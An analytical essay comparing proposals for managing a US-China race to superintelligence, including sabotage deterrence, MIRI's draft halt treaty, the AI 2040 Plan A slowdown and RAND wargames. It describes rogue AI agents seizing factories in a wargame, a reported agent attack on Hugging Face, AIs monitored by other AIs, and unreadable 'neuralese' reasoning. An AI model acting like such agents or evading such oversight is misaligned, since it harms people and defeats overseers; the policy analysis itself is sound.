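Hendrycks and Khoja answer that these dangers come from the race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. They are partly right, because a government that feared domination might attack even without a written doctrine, and countries with weak AI industries, such as Russia, might choose outright war if they lost hope of stealing or disrupting a rival's best models. Agreed escalation ladders and remote data centres could then limit the damage. But a public threat also commits a government to carry it out or look weak, and it gives the armed forces a reason to prepare attacks that they might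 otherwise only have planned.

The rule against hardening risks creating the security dilemma that Jervis described, in which states treat defence as evidence of aggression. If a state protects its project and dismisses demands for openness, Hendrycks and Khoja would take this as ample proof of hostile intent. But a government may want strong security to keep out thieves and terrorists, or because it fears an unprovoked attack. And if better defences ruled out the less escalatory forms of sabotage, only missile strikes would remain, which *Against racing to AGI* (2025) calls a dangerously unstable situation.

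Some of the most effective sabotage would also take place outside both countries. Hendrycks and Khoja note that powerful states could block the supply chains for the best AI hardware for months or years. Many of the chips come from Taiwan, and Rendall and colleagues warn that an AI race would already make a crisis there more likely to end in war.

### Resilience instead of threats

Mueller has since co-written an alternative, *The AGI Rideout Strategy* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026). Frelinger and Mueller blame the race on a belief that the first state to reach AGI will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. They propose that the United States make its AI industry harder to disrupt and develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons, without trying to win the race or slow it down. The aim is to avoid disaster however the technology develops and to keep the country's options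 open.

The strategy changes the payoff for falling behind. In the earlier formula, a state restrains itself only if its confidence that its rival will do the same is at least *a / (a + b)*, where *a* is how much worse it is to restrain alone than to join the race. With *b* at 8, cutting *a* from 72 to 8 lowers the required confidence from 90% to 50%. If resilience makes staying out of an all-out race at least as good as joining it, the state can restrain itself without any confidence that its rival will.

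So Frelinger and Mueller implicitly answer no to the second of the three questions, since a resilient United States would not have to race flat out just because China did. If the lead is also worth too little to justify racing alone, the answer to the first question is yes, and the game is what Oye calls harmony. If the lead is still tempting, the United States has the preferences of a chicken player for whom swerving is tolerable. The strategy's rejection of an overwhelming first-mover advantage suggests harmony. "Restraint" here means only declining an all-out race, since Frelinger and Mueller would not limit the pace of AI progress.

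Mazarr's own proposal, Resilient Equilibrium, has a similar basis. The United States and China would promise not to attack each other's AI projects. The United States would also invest enough to avoid falling decisively behind, and would hide, disperse and harden parts of its AI infrastructure. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps, and sooner in some fields than in others, so there would be no single moment when one state could gain total control. He concedes that a sudden threshold could change this, and that leaders who feared one might act even if it never came.

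The disagreement with MAIM is mostly about how fast a lead could become decisive. If Mazarr is right, threats of sabotage add a risk of war to a problem that governments could manage without them. If Hendrycks and colleagues are right, a promise not to attack would be hard to keep when it mattered most, and hardened data centres would leave the trailing state with only violent ways to stop the leader.

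The two strategies are also hard to combine. If Washington dispersed and hardened its data centres to survive the transition while Beijing followed MAIM, Chinese planners could mistake the American precautions for the start of a bid for dominance.

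## Proposals to halt superintelligence by treaty

MIRI's technical governance team would stop AI development well short of superintelligence, whereas Hendrycks, Mazarr and Mueller would all let ordinary development continue. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty of fifteen articles that would postpone superintelligence, possibly for decades, until people can build it safely. In a 2026 version, Scher and colleagues present the draft as a practical form of the prohibition that the *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for. They think the treaty would work if governments adopted it now, but accept that governments lack the will to do so.

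### What signatories would give up

The United States and China would lead a coalition that other countries could join. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if only the United States paused, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, another country would probably catch up within a couple of years.

The draft measures training in floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps a computer performs.

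| Training run | Rule |
| --- | --- |
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No oversight |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve it, and it may use only techniques on an approved list |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Forbidden, with possible exemptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ FLOP | Forbidden |

Developers already exceed these limits. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had passed 10²⁴ FLOP. People could keep using those models, since many developers have published the weights. Scher and colleagues set the ceiling low because nobody can reliably predict an AI's capabilities before training it. They point out that the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 also set limits below existing levels, which required the naval powers to scrap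 dozens of large warships.

A ceiling on training compute would not limit AI capabilities for long by itself. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, in a little over four years a permitted run of 10²⁴ FLOP would achieve what takes 100 times as much compute today. The draft therefore also restricts research on better general training methods, on training spread across many small sites and on more efficient AI chips. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, stays legal. The leading AI companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff, so inspectors could interview many of them and keep track of where they work. But a few researchers with ordinary computers might develop a new approach to AI without anyone noticing.

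Chips are easier to control. Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s would take two years to reach the training ceiling. Owners could keep their chips and use them to run existing AIs. If inspectors couldn't tell whether a facility was running an old model or training a new one, the facility would have to switch its chips off. Inspectors would also monitor chip factories.

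The draft gives each country 120 days to bring all its clusters under monitoring, but in the timetable that Scher and colleagues attach to it, governments are still finding the smallest clusters two years later. An honest government would be in breach for most of that time, and its rival might not be able to tell whether that government had missed a cluster or hidden it.

### Assurance clauses and enforcement clauses

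Assurance clauses give each side evidence that the other is complying, while enforcement clauses penalize cheating by a state that would otherwise gain from it. Several parts of the draft do both.

| Provision | Assurance | Enforcement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chip register and monitored facilities | Each side learns where the other's chips are | Concentrated chips are easier to disable |
| Joint approval of medium-sized training runs | Inspectors check the code beforehand | Either country can refuse |
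| Short-notice "challenge" inspections | Inspectors reach a suspected site within 24 hours of approval | None directly |
| Protection and asylum for whistleblowers | Insiders can reveal secret projects | Cheats are more likely to be caught |
| Dispute procedure | The accused state explains itself within five days | The coalition's council can take away hardware or call for sanctions |
| "Protective Actions" | The attacker publicly states its limited aims | Sabotage or military strikes, as a last resort |
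| Withdrawal | Twelve months' notice | The departing state gives up its large AI clusters and chip-making equipment |

The collective penalties are weakest against the United States and China, the two countries that matter most. At first they would be the council's only members, and it could act only by consensus. The council would have to approve every challenge inspection and decide whether a party had broken the agreement. Read literally, these rules let either country block an inspection of its own sites or a penalty against itself. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, on which Scher and colleagues model these inspections, an inspection by contrast goes ahead unless three-quarters of that treaty's council votes to stop it.

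A country that blocked an inspection would arouse suspicion, and its rival would still have satellites, spies and inspectors at the declared sites. But the rival would have to punish the country without the council's help. The draft allows a single party with credible evidence of a violation to take Protective Actions, after trying measures such as sanctions if there is time.

This is close to MAIM with written rules. The parties promise not to retaliate against a justified attack, so that sabotage is less likely to lead to war. But a government that has already broken its promise not to build superintelligence might break this one too.

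### Whether the draft assumes an assurance game

Scher and colleagues call the race to superintelligence "lose-lose" and the incentives to cheat "illusory". This describes an assurance game, or what Katzke and Futerman call a trust dilemma. Miotti (2026), in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, starts from the same premise, that no country has an interest in building AI that could wipe out humanity. Scher and colleagues treat force as a last resort that has to deter even leaders who wrongly think a recklessly built superintelligence would benefit them. They therefore expect some leaders to act as if they were in a prisoner's dilemma, and include penalties for that reason.

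Whether the incentive to cheat is an illusion depends on how dangerous superintelligence is. Scher and colleagues think it very dangerous, but argue that even a 10% chance of extinction should persuade governments to stop. Whether it should depends on how much worse extinction is than defeat. Let a controlled victory be worth 1, defeat 0, joint restraint 0.5 and extinction −*k*. A state that races alone with a 10% risk of extinction has an expected payoff of 0.9 − 0.1*k*. Joint restraint is better only if *k* is more than 4, which means the gap between defeat and extinction must be more than four times the gap between victory and defeat. Many citizens would probably agree that it is, but a leader who expects to die if his state is defeated might not.

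The bigger difficulty is that the ban also covers models far less capable than superintelligence. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) notes that developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP by 2025. A country that secretly trained another such model would run little risk of extinction and might gain a commercial or military advantage. The two governments could therefore be in a prisoner's dilemma over violations of this size, even if both dreaded superintelligence.

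The draft tries to close this gap by treating any unauthorised development above its limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, which permits Protective Actions. But those actions must also be proportionate. China might doubt that the United States would bomb a data centre over a model no more capable than those already in use, and might therefore risk a series of small violations. Smaller automatic penalties would deter such violations better than the threat of an attack, but they would have to take effect without the punished country's consent.

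### From today's race to a halt

The published routes to a halt differ most on who moves first. In Scher and colleagues' hypothetical example, the United States and China move together. They begin with a joint declaration that includes a promise not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They then set up secure lines between officials, exchange confidential reports on their most important AI systems and warn each other of large training runs. Next they test ways to verify how chips are used while they negotiate limits, and the agreement takes effect only after that. The early steps are small, which suits an assurance game.

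In its first phase, *A Narrow Path*, from the campaign group ControlAI, would have countries immediately adopt measures to prevent anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. The second phase would add international institutions strong enough to survive rogue projects and rivalry between states. Scientists would not lay the foundations for transformative AI under human control until the third. A country that acts early shows that it is serious, because it gives up something a country planning to cheat would want to keep, but it risks being the only one to restrain itself. If the American lead is only about six months, Washington would have little time to find out whether Beijing was following.

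*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, MIRI's earlier scenario paper, proposes that governments first build an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means of restricting dangerous AI everywhere, and leave the decision to halt until later. Even a government that wants to keep racing could agree to build one, since it would keep the option to race. The danger is that it waits too long to halt. Scher and colleagues argue that a halt must come before anyone trains a dangerous system. After that, inspectors would have to control how people run AIs as well as how they train them, which is much more intrusive.

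These routes work only if leaders come to fear superintelligence more than falling behind. Scher and colleagues judged in mid-2025 that neither the American nor the Chinese government was worried enough to stop. MIRI suggests that a crisis or near miss, public pressure or a better understanding of the danger could change this. According to MIRI's *Summary* of the scenario paper, governments might also choose not to wait for a "warning shot", because a catastrophe could come without one. But the paper treats how to win support as an open research question.

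If a crisis changes leaders' minds, they may not have time to proceed in stages. *The Scramble*, a 2026 forum post, predicts that the first phase of managing superintelligence will resemble the Cuban missile crisis, in which about fifteen people made the main decisions over thirteen days. Governments would then have to use whatever inspection methods and chip records they already had, so even a government that doesn't yet want a treaty has a reason to prepare these early.

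A small or medium-sized country that refused to join would face heavy pressure. Under the draft, signatories would normally deny it AI chips and the machines that make them, and they could also cut off its access to chips over the internet. MIRI argues that a coalition controlling advanced chips, chip factories and cloud access could succeed without every country's agreement. Members could keep using AI under supervision, so many governments might join even if they didn't share MIRI's fears. The coalition would not exist if the United States or China refused, and Scher and colleagues accept that any workable agreement needs both.

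### What the halt would cost

Scher and colleagues concede that their plan "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI". It would also forgo useful AI capabilities, impose costs on industry and financial markets, and risk exposing secrets to inspectors. They accept these drawbacks because they expect a race to end much worse.

An American government that expected to win would object that identical ceilings for both countries would let Chinese developers draw level with American ones, and that the draft offers Washington no special compensation. In the deadlock of *AI 2027*, the leading country refuses this trade. China might have to give something up too, because the draft restricts research on making better AI chips. If that restriction covered Chinese efforts to match Taiwan's factories, the agreement would end the American lead in models but preserve the American advantage in chips, which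 might make it easier for Washington to accept and harder for Beijing.

Scher and colleagues also admit that governments could abuse the monitoring of chips and researchers. They argue that the present course is worse because it could leave between one and ten people in control of an aligned superintelligence. That is a good reason to prefer the halt to a race that ends in superintelligence, but it is less persuasive to someone who would see only the surveillance because they doubt that superintelligence is coming.

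### When a treaty fails inside a state

Both governments might want to comply but be unable to make everyone under them do so. ControlAI wants national AI regulators to be independent of political decisions, but Chinese regulators answer to the Communist Party. In 2020, for example, they stopped the finance company Ant Group's share sale at the last minute after its founder publicly criticised China's financial regulation. A regulator that responds to political signals might become lenient once the leadership lost interest in the treaty.

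Local officials are a separate problem for enforcement, because Beijing rewards them for growth and investment. During China's 2013–2017 campaign against air pollution, local governments in Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions and disabled monitors to protect their industries. A province with a successful AI company might delay inspectors for the same reason. Smuggling would also make enforcement harder, and Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China.

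In the United States, the obstacles are more likely to come from courts, Congress and elections. A formal treaty needs the votes of two-thirds of the senators present. If the government seized chips, it might have to pay for them under the Fifth Amendment. Scher and colleagues compare their proposed research ban with the rule that information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment someone produces it, but the Supreme Court has never decided whether that rule violates freedom of speech. A later president could also withdraw the United States from the agreement, as happened in 2019 with the treaty on intermediate-range missiles.

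These failures are dangerous partly because a foreign government can't easily tell weakness from bad faith. A hidden cluster in a Chinese province might belong to a company deceiving Beijing or to Beijing itself, so Washington could launch a Protective Action against a government that was trying to comply. The five days allowed for an explanation help only if the central government can find out what happened in that time.

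The best reply is to rely less on national regulators. Hebei and Shandong changed their behaviour when Beijing sent its own inspection teams, and the International Atomic Energy Agency already works with Chinese agencies to inspect civilian nuclear sites, although those agencies are part of Party-led ministries. The MIRI draft would likewise put foreign inspectors in monitored data centres and allow American and Chinese auditors inside high-risk organisations. Foreign inspection should work best for large facilities. Finding clusters of around a hundred chips would still depend heavily on domestic police, because foreign agencies could not easily run sting operations against smugglers.

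### Ending the halt, or losing it

The agreement has no end date. Outside the treaty text, Scher and colleagues suggest lifting the restrictions once researchers have spent years successfully solving alignment problems and broadly agree on methods that work for superintelligence. They would also want strong controls on misuse and a cautious, globally monitored development project. Every council member would have to consent to any change in the treaty, so either the United States or China could prolong the halt after the other thought it safe to resume.

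The government that wanted to resume might then leave the treaty. It would have to give a year's notice and surrender its large AI clusters, but Scher and colleagues acknowledge that sanctions did not stop North Korea after it left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. A superpower would be much harder to coerce. The government might also resume training without giving notice. The paper's figures imply that a data centre with 100,000 H100s could reach the treaty's training ceiling in under three hours and complete a run 100 times that size in about 12 days. Inspectors at the site would probably notice at once, but other governments would have less than two weeks to stop the run.

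The resumed race could be faster than the one the treaty had interrupted if factories had kept producing chips throughout the halt, since both countries would restart with more compute. The draft lets the council limit chip production for this reason, and the research ban should keep training methods from improving much in the meantime. If both measures held, the two countries would restart roughly where they had stopped, and alignment researchers would have gained several years. But the American lead would be gone, so the new race would probably be closer.

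Destroying the chips and closing the factories would make any collapse of the treaty much less dangerous, because a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. Scher and colleagues would keep them so that people can go on using existing AI, and because they think a milder agreement is more likely to be adopted. They mention a compromise in which American and Chinese officials install switches that could permanently shut down the chips in each other's data centres. Each government would have to trust its rival not to use the switches during an unrelated crisis, such as one over Taiwan.

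## AI 2040: Plan A and the verified slowdown

MIRI's draft treaty would halt AI development for as long as alignment research takes. The AI Futures Project, which also wrote *AI 2027*, expects any such treaty to break down eventually and argues in *AI 2040: Plan A* (July 2026) that the world should use the time before it does. It recommends that the United States and China jointly slow AI research without stopping it, so that superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030, and calls this "the least bad plan we currently know of".

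Like *AI 2027*, the plan is a year-by-year story, but it assumes that the US government makes only good decisions while every other country follows its own interests, even when that means thwarting the Americans. The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario, explains this assumption in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The story can therefore show why China might sign a deal and whether the deal would last, but it can't show that an American government would offer one.

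### From the deal to 2040

In the scenario, AI dominates the 2028 presidential election, and the candidates argue over five options, which Daniel Kokotajlo described to Lawfare in August 2026. Under Plan D, the default, the United States races at full speed. Under Plan C, it uses a few months of its lead to work on safety, much as Aschenbrenner proposes. Plan B adds measures to slow China down against its will, from strict export controls to sabotage and military strikes. Plan A is the verified slowdown, and the S in Plan S stands for "shut it all down".

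The new president chooses Plan A and proposes joint regulation to Beijing. China's leaders share the American fear that events are moving too fast. They are also losing the race, so an enforced tie would improve their position.

Both governments declare their compute and temporarily stop training new models. They take joint control of the supply of new chips, which only a few companies can design or make, and trace existing chips through sales records. The team estimates that this would find 98.5% of the existing chips. The chips then go to data centres that the other side can audit. The monitoring equipment would take a year or two to develop. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026) puts the cost at less than $10 billion for the initial hardware, plus an extra 0.1% to 1% on the price of each new data centre.

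In the early 2030s, the existing companies resume training under a ceiling on capabilities that the United States and China raise together. Most of the progress comes from additional compute, because the deal holds back new algorithms. The economy still grows so fast that governments limit it to one doubling a year. Alexander's strategic reason for a common limit is that if the American economy grew by 150% a year and the Chinese by 100%, the United States would gain a ninefold advantage within a decade. By 2036 or 2037 only 8% of Americans have paid work, and a "citizen's dividend" supports the rest.

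In the mid-2030s the two countries pause again, once AIs are about as capable as the best human experts. Huge numbers of these AIs work on alignment inside guarded data centres whose network connections are so slow that copying out a model's weights would take decades. The researchers don't have to assume these AIs are trustworthy, because AIs from other companies and countries watch everything they do. If alignment remains unsolved, the pause can continue indefinitely.

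The last step comes around 2040, once people are very sure that the AIs are aligned. Governments give them the final say over nuclear weapons and similar powers, while human leaders still run ordinary policy. If a president tried to launch a nuclear strike for no reason, the AI would refuse. In the story, superintelligence follows soon after, but Alexander would wait until 2100 if the AIs advised it.

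### What openness, diffusion and exposed compute change

Under "total research transparency", companies publish what happens in their training data centres, including their methods and experiments, but keep model weights secret and customers' conversations private. Transparency lowers the gain from secrecy, because a company or country that discovers a better algorithm in a monitored laboratory can't keep it to itself. It also makes joint restraint more valuable to the country that is behind, because that country receives the leader's research.

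*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) gives that exchange some formal support. It models a technology race in which the trailing state gives up one dangerous line of work and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The pact can enforce itself because each side would lose by leaving it. But when the rewards of being ahead are high, the pact works only if the gap between the rivals is neither too small nor too large. Plan A would shrink the gap each year, so a bargain that suited both sides in 2029 might not suit them in 2035.

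Openness also helps anyone who breaks the agreement. Companies may study new algorithms if they publish them, and an international consortium decides which are too dangerous to use. Tom Davidson points out in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* (2026) that a defector could therefore adopt all the banned techniques almost at once. Publishing research removes the advantage of doing it secretly, but a country can still gain by secretly using the banned techniques.

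Openness and the slower pace let more companies in more countries reach the frontier, and this diffusion makes a small lead less valuable. Kokotajlo also considers the spread of power a benefit in itself. He told Lawfare that even several leading companies are "a monopoly waiting to happen" if one government can nationalise them all. The drawbacks are that the United States gives up most of its lead and that each country that catches up is another that could defect.

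Slowing algorithms while compute grows means that anyone who broke the deal could race much faster than before. The plan tries to deter this through mutually assured compute destruction. The United States builds its new data centres in Mongolia and China builds its own in Canada, where the rival could easily seize them. The chips also need regular "continue" messages from the other side. If the deal collapses, each country loses the compute it has built since signing and falls back on a reserve equal to what it had before.

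In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Zvi Mowshowitz calls this a version of MAIM. The main difference is that both governments agree in advance on what may be destroyed, and most of it is on foreign soil. In the terms used earlier for sabotage, this raises *s*, the chance that the attack works, and lowers *q*, the chance that the victim responds with war. Kokotajlo calls it a fail-safe that the plan could do without, though at greater risk. Without it, he expects that frightened governments would fire missiles at each other's homelands.

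### An American defection, step by step

An American president who decided to break the deal late in the 2030s could follow the strategy that Davidson sets out. American agencies would first interfere with the monitoring equipment, then secretly start an intelligence explosion in the Mongolian data centres, sending improved weights and research home as they went. They would also prepare to defend the sites and to attack China's data centres if Beijing noticed.

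China might have very little time. Davidson says total compute would grow about a hundredfold between 2030 and 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. He reports the team's estimate that ten times as much compute makes an intelligence explosion five times as fast, but Kokotajlo later guessed roughly three times. The table applies both figures to an explosion that would have taken a year in 2030.

| Year the deal breaks | Compute compared with 2030 | Length if tenfold compute means five times the speed | Length if it means three times the speed |
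| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2033 | 100 times | About two weeks | About six weeks |
| 2040 | 10,000 times | About 14 hours | Four to five days |

Six weeks would give inspectors time to report an anomaly and leaders time to meet, but 14 hours would hardly be enough to confirm that the anomaly was real. The estimate of how much research depends on compute therefore matters a great deal, and Kokotajlo says his figure is a guess.

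If China notices in time, it has to decide whether to destroy the American data centres, knowing that it would lose its own. In the scenario, the United States has 35% of the world's compute in 2040 and China has 20%. If both lost their data centres, they would be left with their reserves, and the American reserves are ten times as large as China's. The Americans might also have their new weights safely at home. So a Chinese government that wanted above all to win would do better to keep its data centres and race.

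China would have a reason to carry out the threat only if it believed that a fast intelligence explosion would probably escape everyone's control. Even then, it would have to accept enormous destruction. Robots could quickly replace the lost chips, so China would also have to destroy chip factories and automated industry, which by then would make up most of the physical economy on both sides.

The incentives look different if China cheats. Destroying the new data centres would raise the United States' compute advantage from less than 2:1 to 10:1. The United States would still suffer the economic loss, but it would be further ahead in the race that followed. The threat should therefore deter China better than it deters the United States.

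A small calculation shows when keeping the deal remains the best choice. Let *V* be what a country expects from defecting if nobody stops it, *X* what it expects if the rival destroys its compute, and *r* the value of keeping the deal. It should keep the deal if the chance of destruction in time, *d*, satisfies

*d > (V − r) / (V − X)*

If *r* is 0.5 and *X* is 0.2, a 40% chance of destruction is enough to deter a government that sees a 30% risk of losing control and so puts *V* at 0.7. Deterring a government that sees only a 5% risk, and so puts *V* at 0.95, takes a 60% chance. If detection, the decision to act and the destruction each have an 80% chance of success, *d* is about 51%, which would deter the first government but not the second.

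Success at alignment therefore makes cheating more tempting. The deal is probably weakest just before the final step, when leaders have begun to trust their AIs but have not yet given them the power to enforce the peace. Shared prosperity reduces the temptation. If the economic boom raised *r* to 0.7, a one-in-three chance of destruction would deter even the confident government.

### Davidson's alternative and the authors' reply

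Davidson compares the extra compute to dry tinder piled up inside a city while people hold back a fire. He worries most that governments would not carry out the destruction, since presidents change and public support for a slowdown may fade. He notes that Nvidia has already persuaded the US government to lift export controls on its chips, and that the pressure against wrecking most of the economy would be far greater.

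One remedy he offers is to let highly reliable AIs bomb the data centres after a violation without human approval. This resembles the treaty-enforcing AI of *AI 2027* and has the same weakness, since governments would have to give an AI control of bombs before they had finished working out which AIs to trust.

More countries would also make enforcement harder. If Europe caught up, it might put some data centres within American reach and others within Chinese reach. The United States would then need China's help to stop a European breakout, and could not stop one that China had joined.

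Davidson's preferred alternative reverses the plan. Governments would at first ban new data centres and chip factories and let AI improve slowly through better software. If the agreement broke down, there would be less compute available for a race. He argues that this also keeps more options open, because governments can add compute later but will be very reluctant to destroy it once it is built.

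He accepts that better software is more likely than better hardware to leak to secret projects. He also accepts that, with limited compute, developers may have to rely on smaller models that reason in "neuralese", internal signals that people can't read, instead of larger ones that reason in words. That would make the AIs harder to supervise, a serious disadvantage in a plan whose purpose is safety.

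*Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* concedes much of this, saying that a version that limited compute instead of algorithms could meet Davidson's concern and would be easier to enforce. Someone at Lightcone, an organisation whose staff spent months on the scenario, commenting under the AI Futures Project's announcement, favours either Plan S or a "Plan A*" built on tight compute limits, and thinks such limits could in many cases gain 15 to 30 years by themselves. Nobody has yet worked out that version in as much detail as the original.

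Another criticism is that Plan A doesn't settle what counts as cheating. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* calls it half a deal, because it explains at length how governments would see each other's compute but gives no real procedure for deciding what to allow. Each country is meant to regulate its own companies, and to discuss and perhaps ban whatever worries the others. That may be enough while the two governments broadly agree. But mutually assured destruction needs a clear trigger, and if Washington considers a new training method safe and Beijing doesn't, each could sincerely accuse the other of breaking the deal.

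### Plan A and a full halt

AI 2040 does not firmly oppose a complete halt, and says that Plan S "might even be better" than Plan A. Its authors would choose Plan S if they expected the treaty to last and thought that more capable AIs would add little to safety research. They prefer Plan A because they doubt the treaty would last and expect those AIs to help a great deal. They think even a well-run Plan S could plausibly collapse within a decade or so into another dangerous race.

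Alexander gives several reasons for hurrying. Arms treaties tend not to last. Russia and the United States kept their START agreements going for a few decades, but the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely survived two years. A secret project using the untraced 1.5% of chips might succeed after somewhat more than a decade. Better chips and algorithms will eventually let people train dangerous AI on ordinary university hardware, and inspectors could not find every project then. A longer wait also leaves more time for a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic that aligned AI might have prevented.

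Supporters of a halt could reply that the danger of collapse also counts against Plan A. If both treaties failed after ten years, Plan A would leave behind far more compute than the MIRI draft, which limits chip production. The early start would be worth the risk if Plan A's AIs had solved alignment by then, but if they hadn't and nobody carried out the destruction, the world would be worse off than if it had waited.

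Some critics would also restrict the research that Plan A would make public. In the discussion under the AI Futures Project's announcement, one argues that open publication could spread an algorithm efficient enough to run a superintelligence on modest hardware. He would allow only researchers with security clearance to share advanced work, with both governments monitoring them. A commenter replied that Washington and Beijing would then both have the algorithm, and each could run it in secret. Each government would hold back only if it feared superintelligence enough to refuse it even while suspecting the other of using it.

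Another supporter of a long halt would use the time to make people more intelligent, so that a wiser generation could decide what to build. One of the plan's authors replied that raising the intelligence of most of the population would almost certainly take more than 30 years. A treaty that lasted only a decade or two would end before those people grew up. The choice between the two plans therefore depends mainly on how long an agreement could last, and a few nuclear treaties provide little evidence about that.

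### Getting the United States to agree

The scenario explains China's consent better than America's. America's lead makes Beijing willing to sign, but it also gives Washington a reason to refuse, as it does in *AI 2027*. In Plan A, the American president offers a treaty anyway because a series of alarming AI releases has convinced him that nobody is in control. In the earlier notation, *p*, his estimate of the chance that a race ends in a controlled American victory, has fallen below the value of joint restraint.

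That could happen, but the authors assume it rather than argue for it. They expect the leading AI companies to oppose the deal strongly, and Semafor reports that accelerationists, who want AI to advance as fast as possible, have already dismissed the fears behind it. Davidson adds an objection that an American president would certainly hear. Plan A would let China nearly catch up in compute and algorithms, so if the deal failed, China might win the next race and leave one dictator ruling the world. He still thinks the plan reduces the danger from AI itself by much more than it increases the danger of such a dictatorship.

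Kokotajlo and his coauthors put the chance of Plan A or something like it at only 5% to 20%, according to 80,000 Hours, and Kokotajlo sees about a 15% risk of total catastrophe even if governments adopt it. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, he raised his estimate for Plan A from 15% to 18% and cut his estimate for Plan D from 30% to 20%, as the host of the Lawfare interview noted. At least seven of the ten points Plan D lost must have gone to options other than Plan A. The attack apparently made him think a US slowdown was more likely, but had much less effect on how likely he thought this kind of deal with China was.

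Kokotajlo also regrets the order of events in the scenario. Almost nothing important happens until the two governments reach a deal, apart from modest reforms such as an AI transparency law in 2027. He now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to do the same. He expects domestic rules to be easier to pass, since many Americans want them whatever China does. He also argues that Chinese developers rely heavily on American progress, so slowing the United States would slow China too.

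If he is right, the leader loses less by restraining itself alone than the original story implies, and Washington could begin before it was sure Beijing would do the same. The argument works only while China is following. Kokotajlo puts the American lead at about six months, and a Chinese company that closed the gap would have less American work left to copy. Total transparency would also have to wait for the deal, because publishing American methods earlier would help China catch up without requiring anything of it in return.

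## What players do in AGI wargames

In *AI 2040: Plan A*, Kokotajlo and his coauthors decide what the American president offers China. In a wargame, players who didn't write the scenario make such decisions, and they may surprise its designers. Players of AGI wargames have raced, stolen models, fired missiles at data centres and sometimes agreed to stop. But the designers choose which countries have players, what those players know and what counts as winning.

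### RAND's "Day After" exercises

The research organisation RAND had completed 52 runs of nine AGI crisis scenarios when it published its first results. The scenarios included Two Moonshots, Cyber Surprise and Robot Insurgency. Rich Girven, who works on the series, put the total at more than 1,400 player hours. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* reports that the organisation has now completed hundreds of runs.

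*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), one of a series of RAND reports with that title, explains the method. Ten to 16 people usually play the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, a group of senior officials who advise the president. A facilitator plays the National Security Advisor. An expert briefs the players on a crisis set 12 to 18 months ahead, in a world otherwise like today's, and they discuss options that their imaginary staffs have prepared. The crisis then changes, usually for the worse, and they discuss it again. Players represent the interests of their office but don't have to imitate anyone who has held it. A session lasts two hours and needs no preparation, so RAND can repeat it with many groups.

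Smith and colleagues expect American policy on AGI to develop mostly through crises, because nobody can foresee the technology's effects well enough to legislate for them in advance. Notetakers therefore record what the players needed to know, which capabilities they wished they had and which plans they wanted ready. Girven describes the goal as "not prediction but preparedness". RAND did not design the exercises to find out whether the United States would race.

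### Two Moonshots

*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports six runs of Two Moonshots, the scenario closest to the race in the published narratives. In the first turn, American intelligence agencies report that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on a programme to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American company says it has crossed a performance threshold that amounts to AGI and asks the government for direct support.

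Players first had to decide whether to believe China's timetable and the company's announcement. Both rested on technical claims, and the players wanted the government to be able to judge such claims for itself. They also debated what was holding American companies back. Many favoured capital investment and looser energy regulation, and some suggested giving the laboratories access to proprietary, sensitive or even classified data. These ideas resemble the government support that the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended, although the players arrived at them in a two-hour discussion of a crisis.

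Players disagreed about what to do about China. Those who worried more about falling behind than about threats to humanity wanted to hinder Chinese AI or speed up American AI. Those who stressed safety were prepared to give up some of the American advantage to reach an entente, or understanding, with Beijing. Players' choices depended heavily on what they thought AGI would be worth to the first country to get it. Those who expected a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, one that would have to bypass the government's normal procedures. They were also more willing to consider options that would help American AI but make a crisis with China more dangerous.

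The players who wanted an entente evidently preferred joint restraint to a joint race, so for them the game was not deadlock. The other players' preferences are harder to infer, because the briefing told them that China was already sprinting, and racing in response fits a prisoner's dilemma, an assurance game or deadlock. To distinguish among the three, the facilitator would have to ask what the players would do if China had verifiably stopped, or if both countries could stop together, but the script starts with China sprinting.

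Predd and colleagues report that players wanted the government to follow frontier AI closely at home and abroad and to assess quickly whether an AGI gave its owner a lasting advantage. Players also wanted an agreed framework for working with AI companies before the technology became more powerful. A government could do all of this without first deciding whether to race.

### Robot Insurgency

Smith and colleagues ran Robot Insurgency four times, starting in spring 2025. In the game, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots and utilities kills 26 people in Los Angeles, other countries report similar attacks, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later, the government learns that AI agents that nobody controls carried out the attack and are now taking over factories.

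The players' attitude to China depended on whom they blamed for the attack. If Beijing had launched it, they considered it an act of war and wanted to forestall Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If a rogue AI had done it, they wanted China's help at once to lock down networks. They thought the United States could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its close cooperation, so in the meantime they looked for measures that made sense in either case, such as hardening critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that the attackers might have reached.

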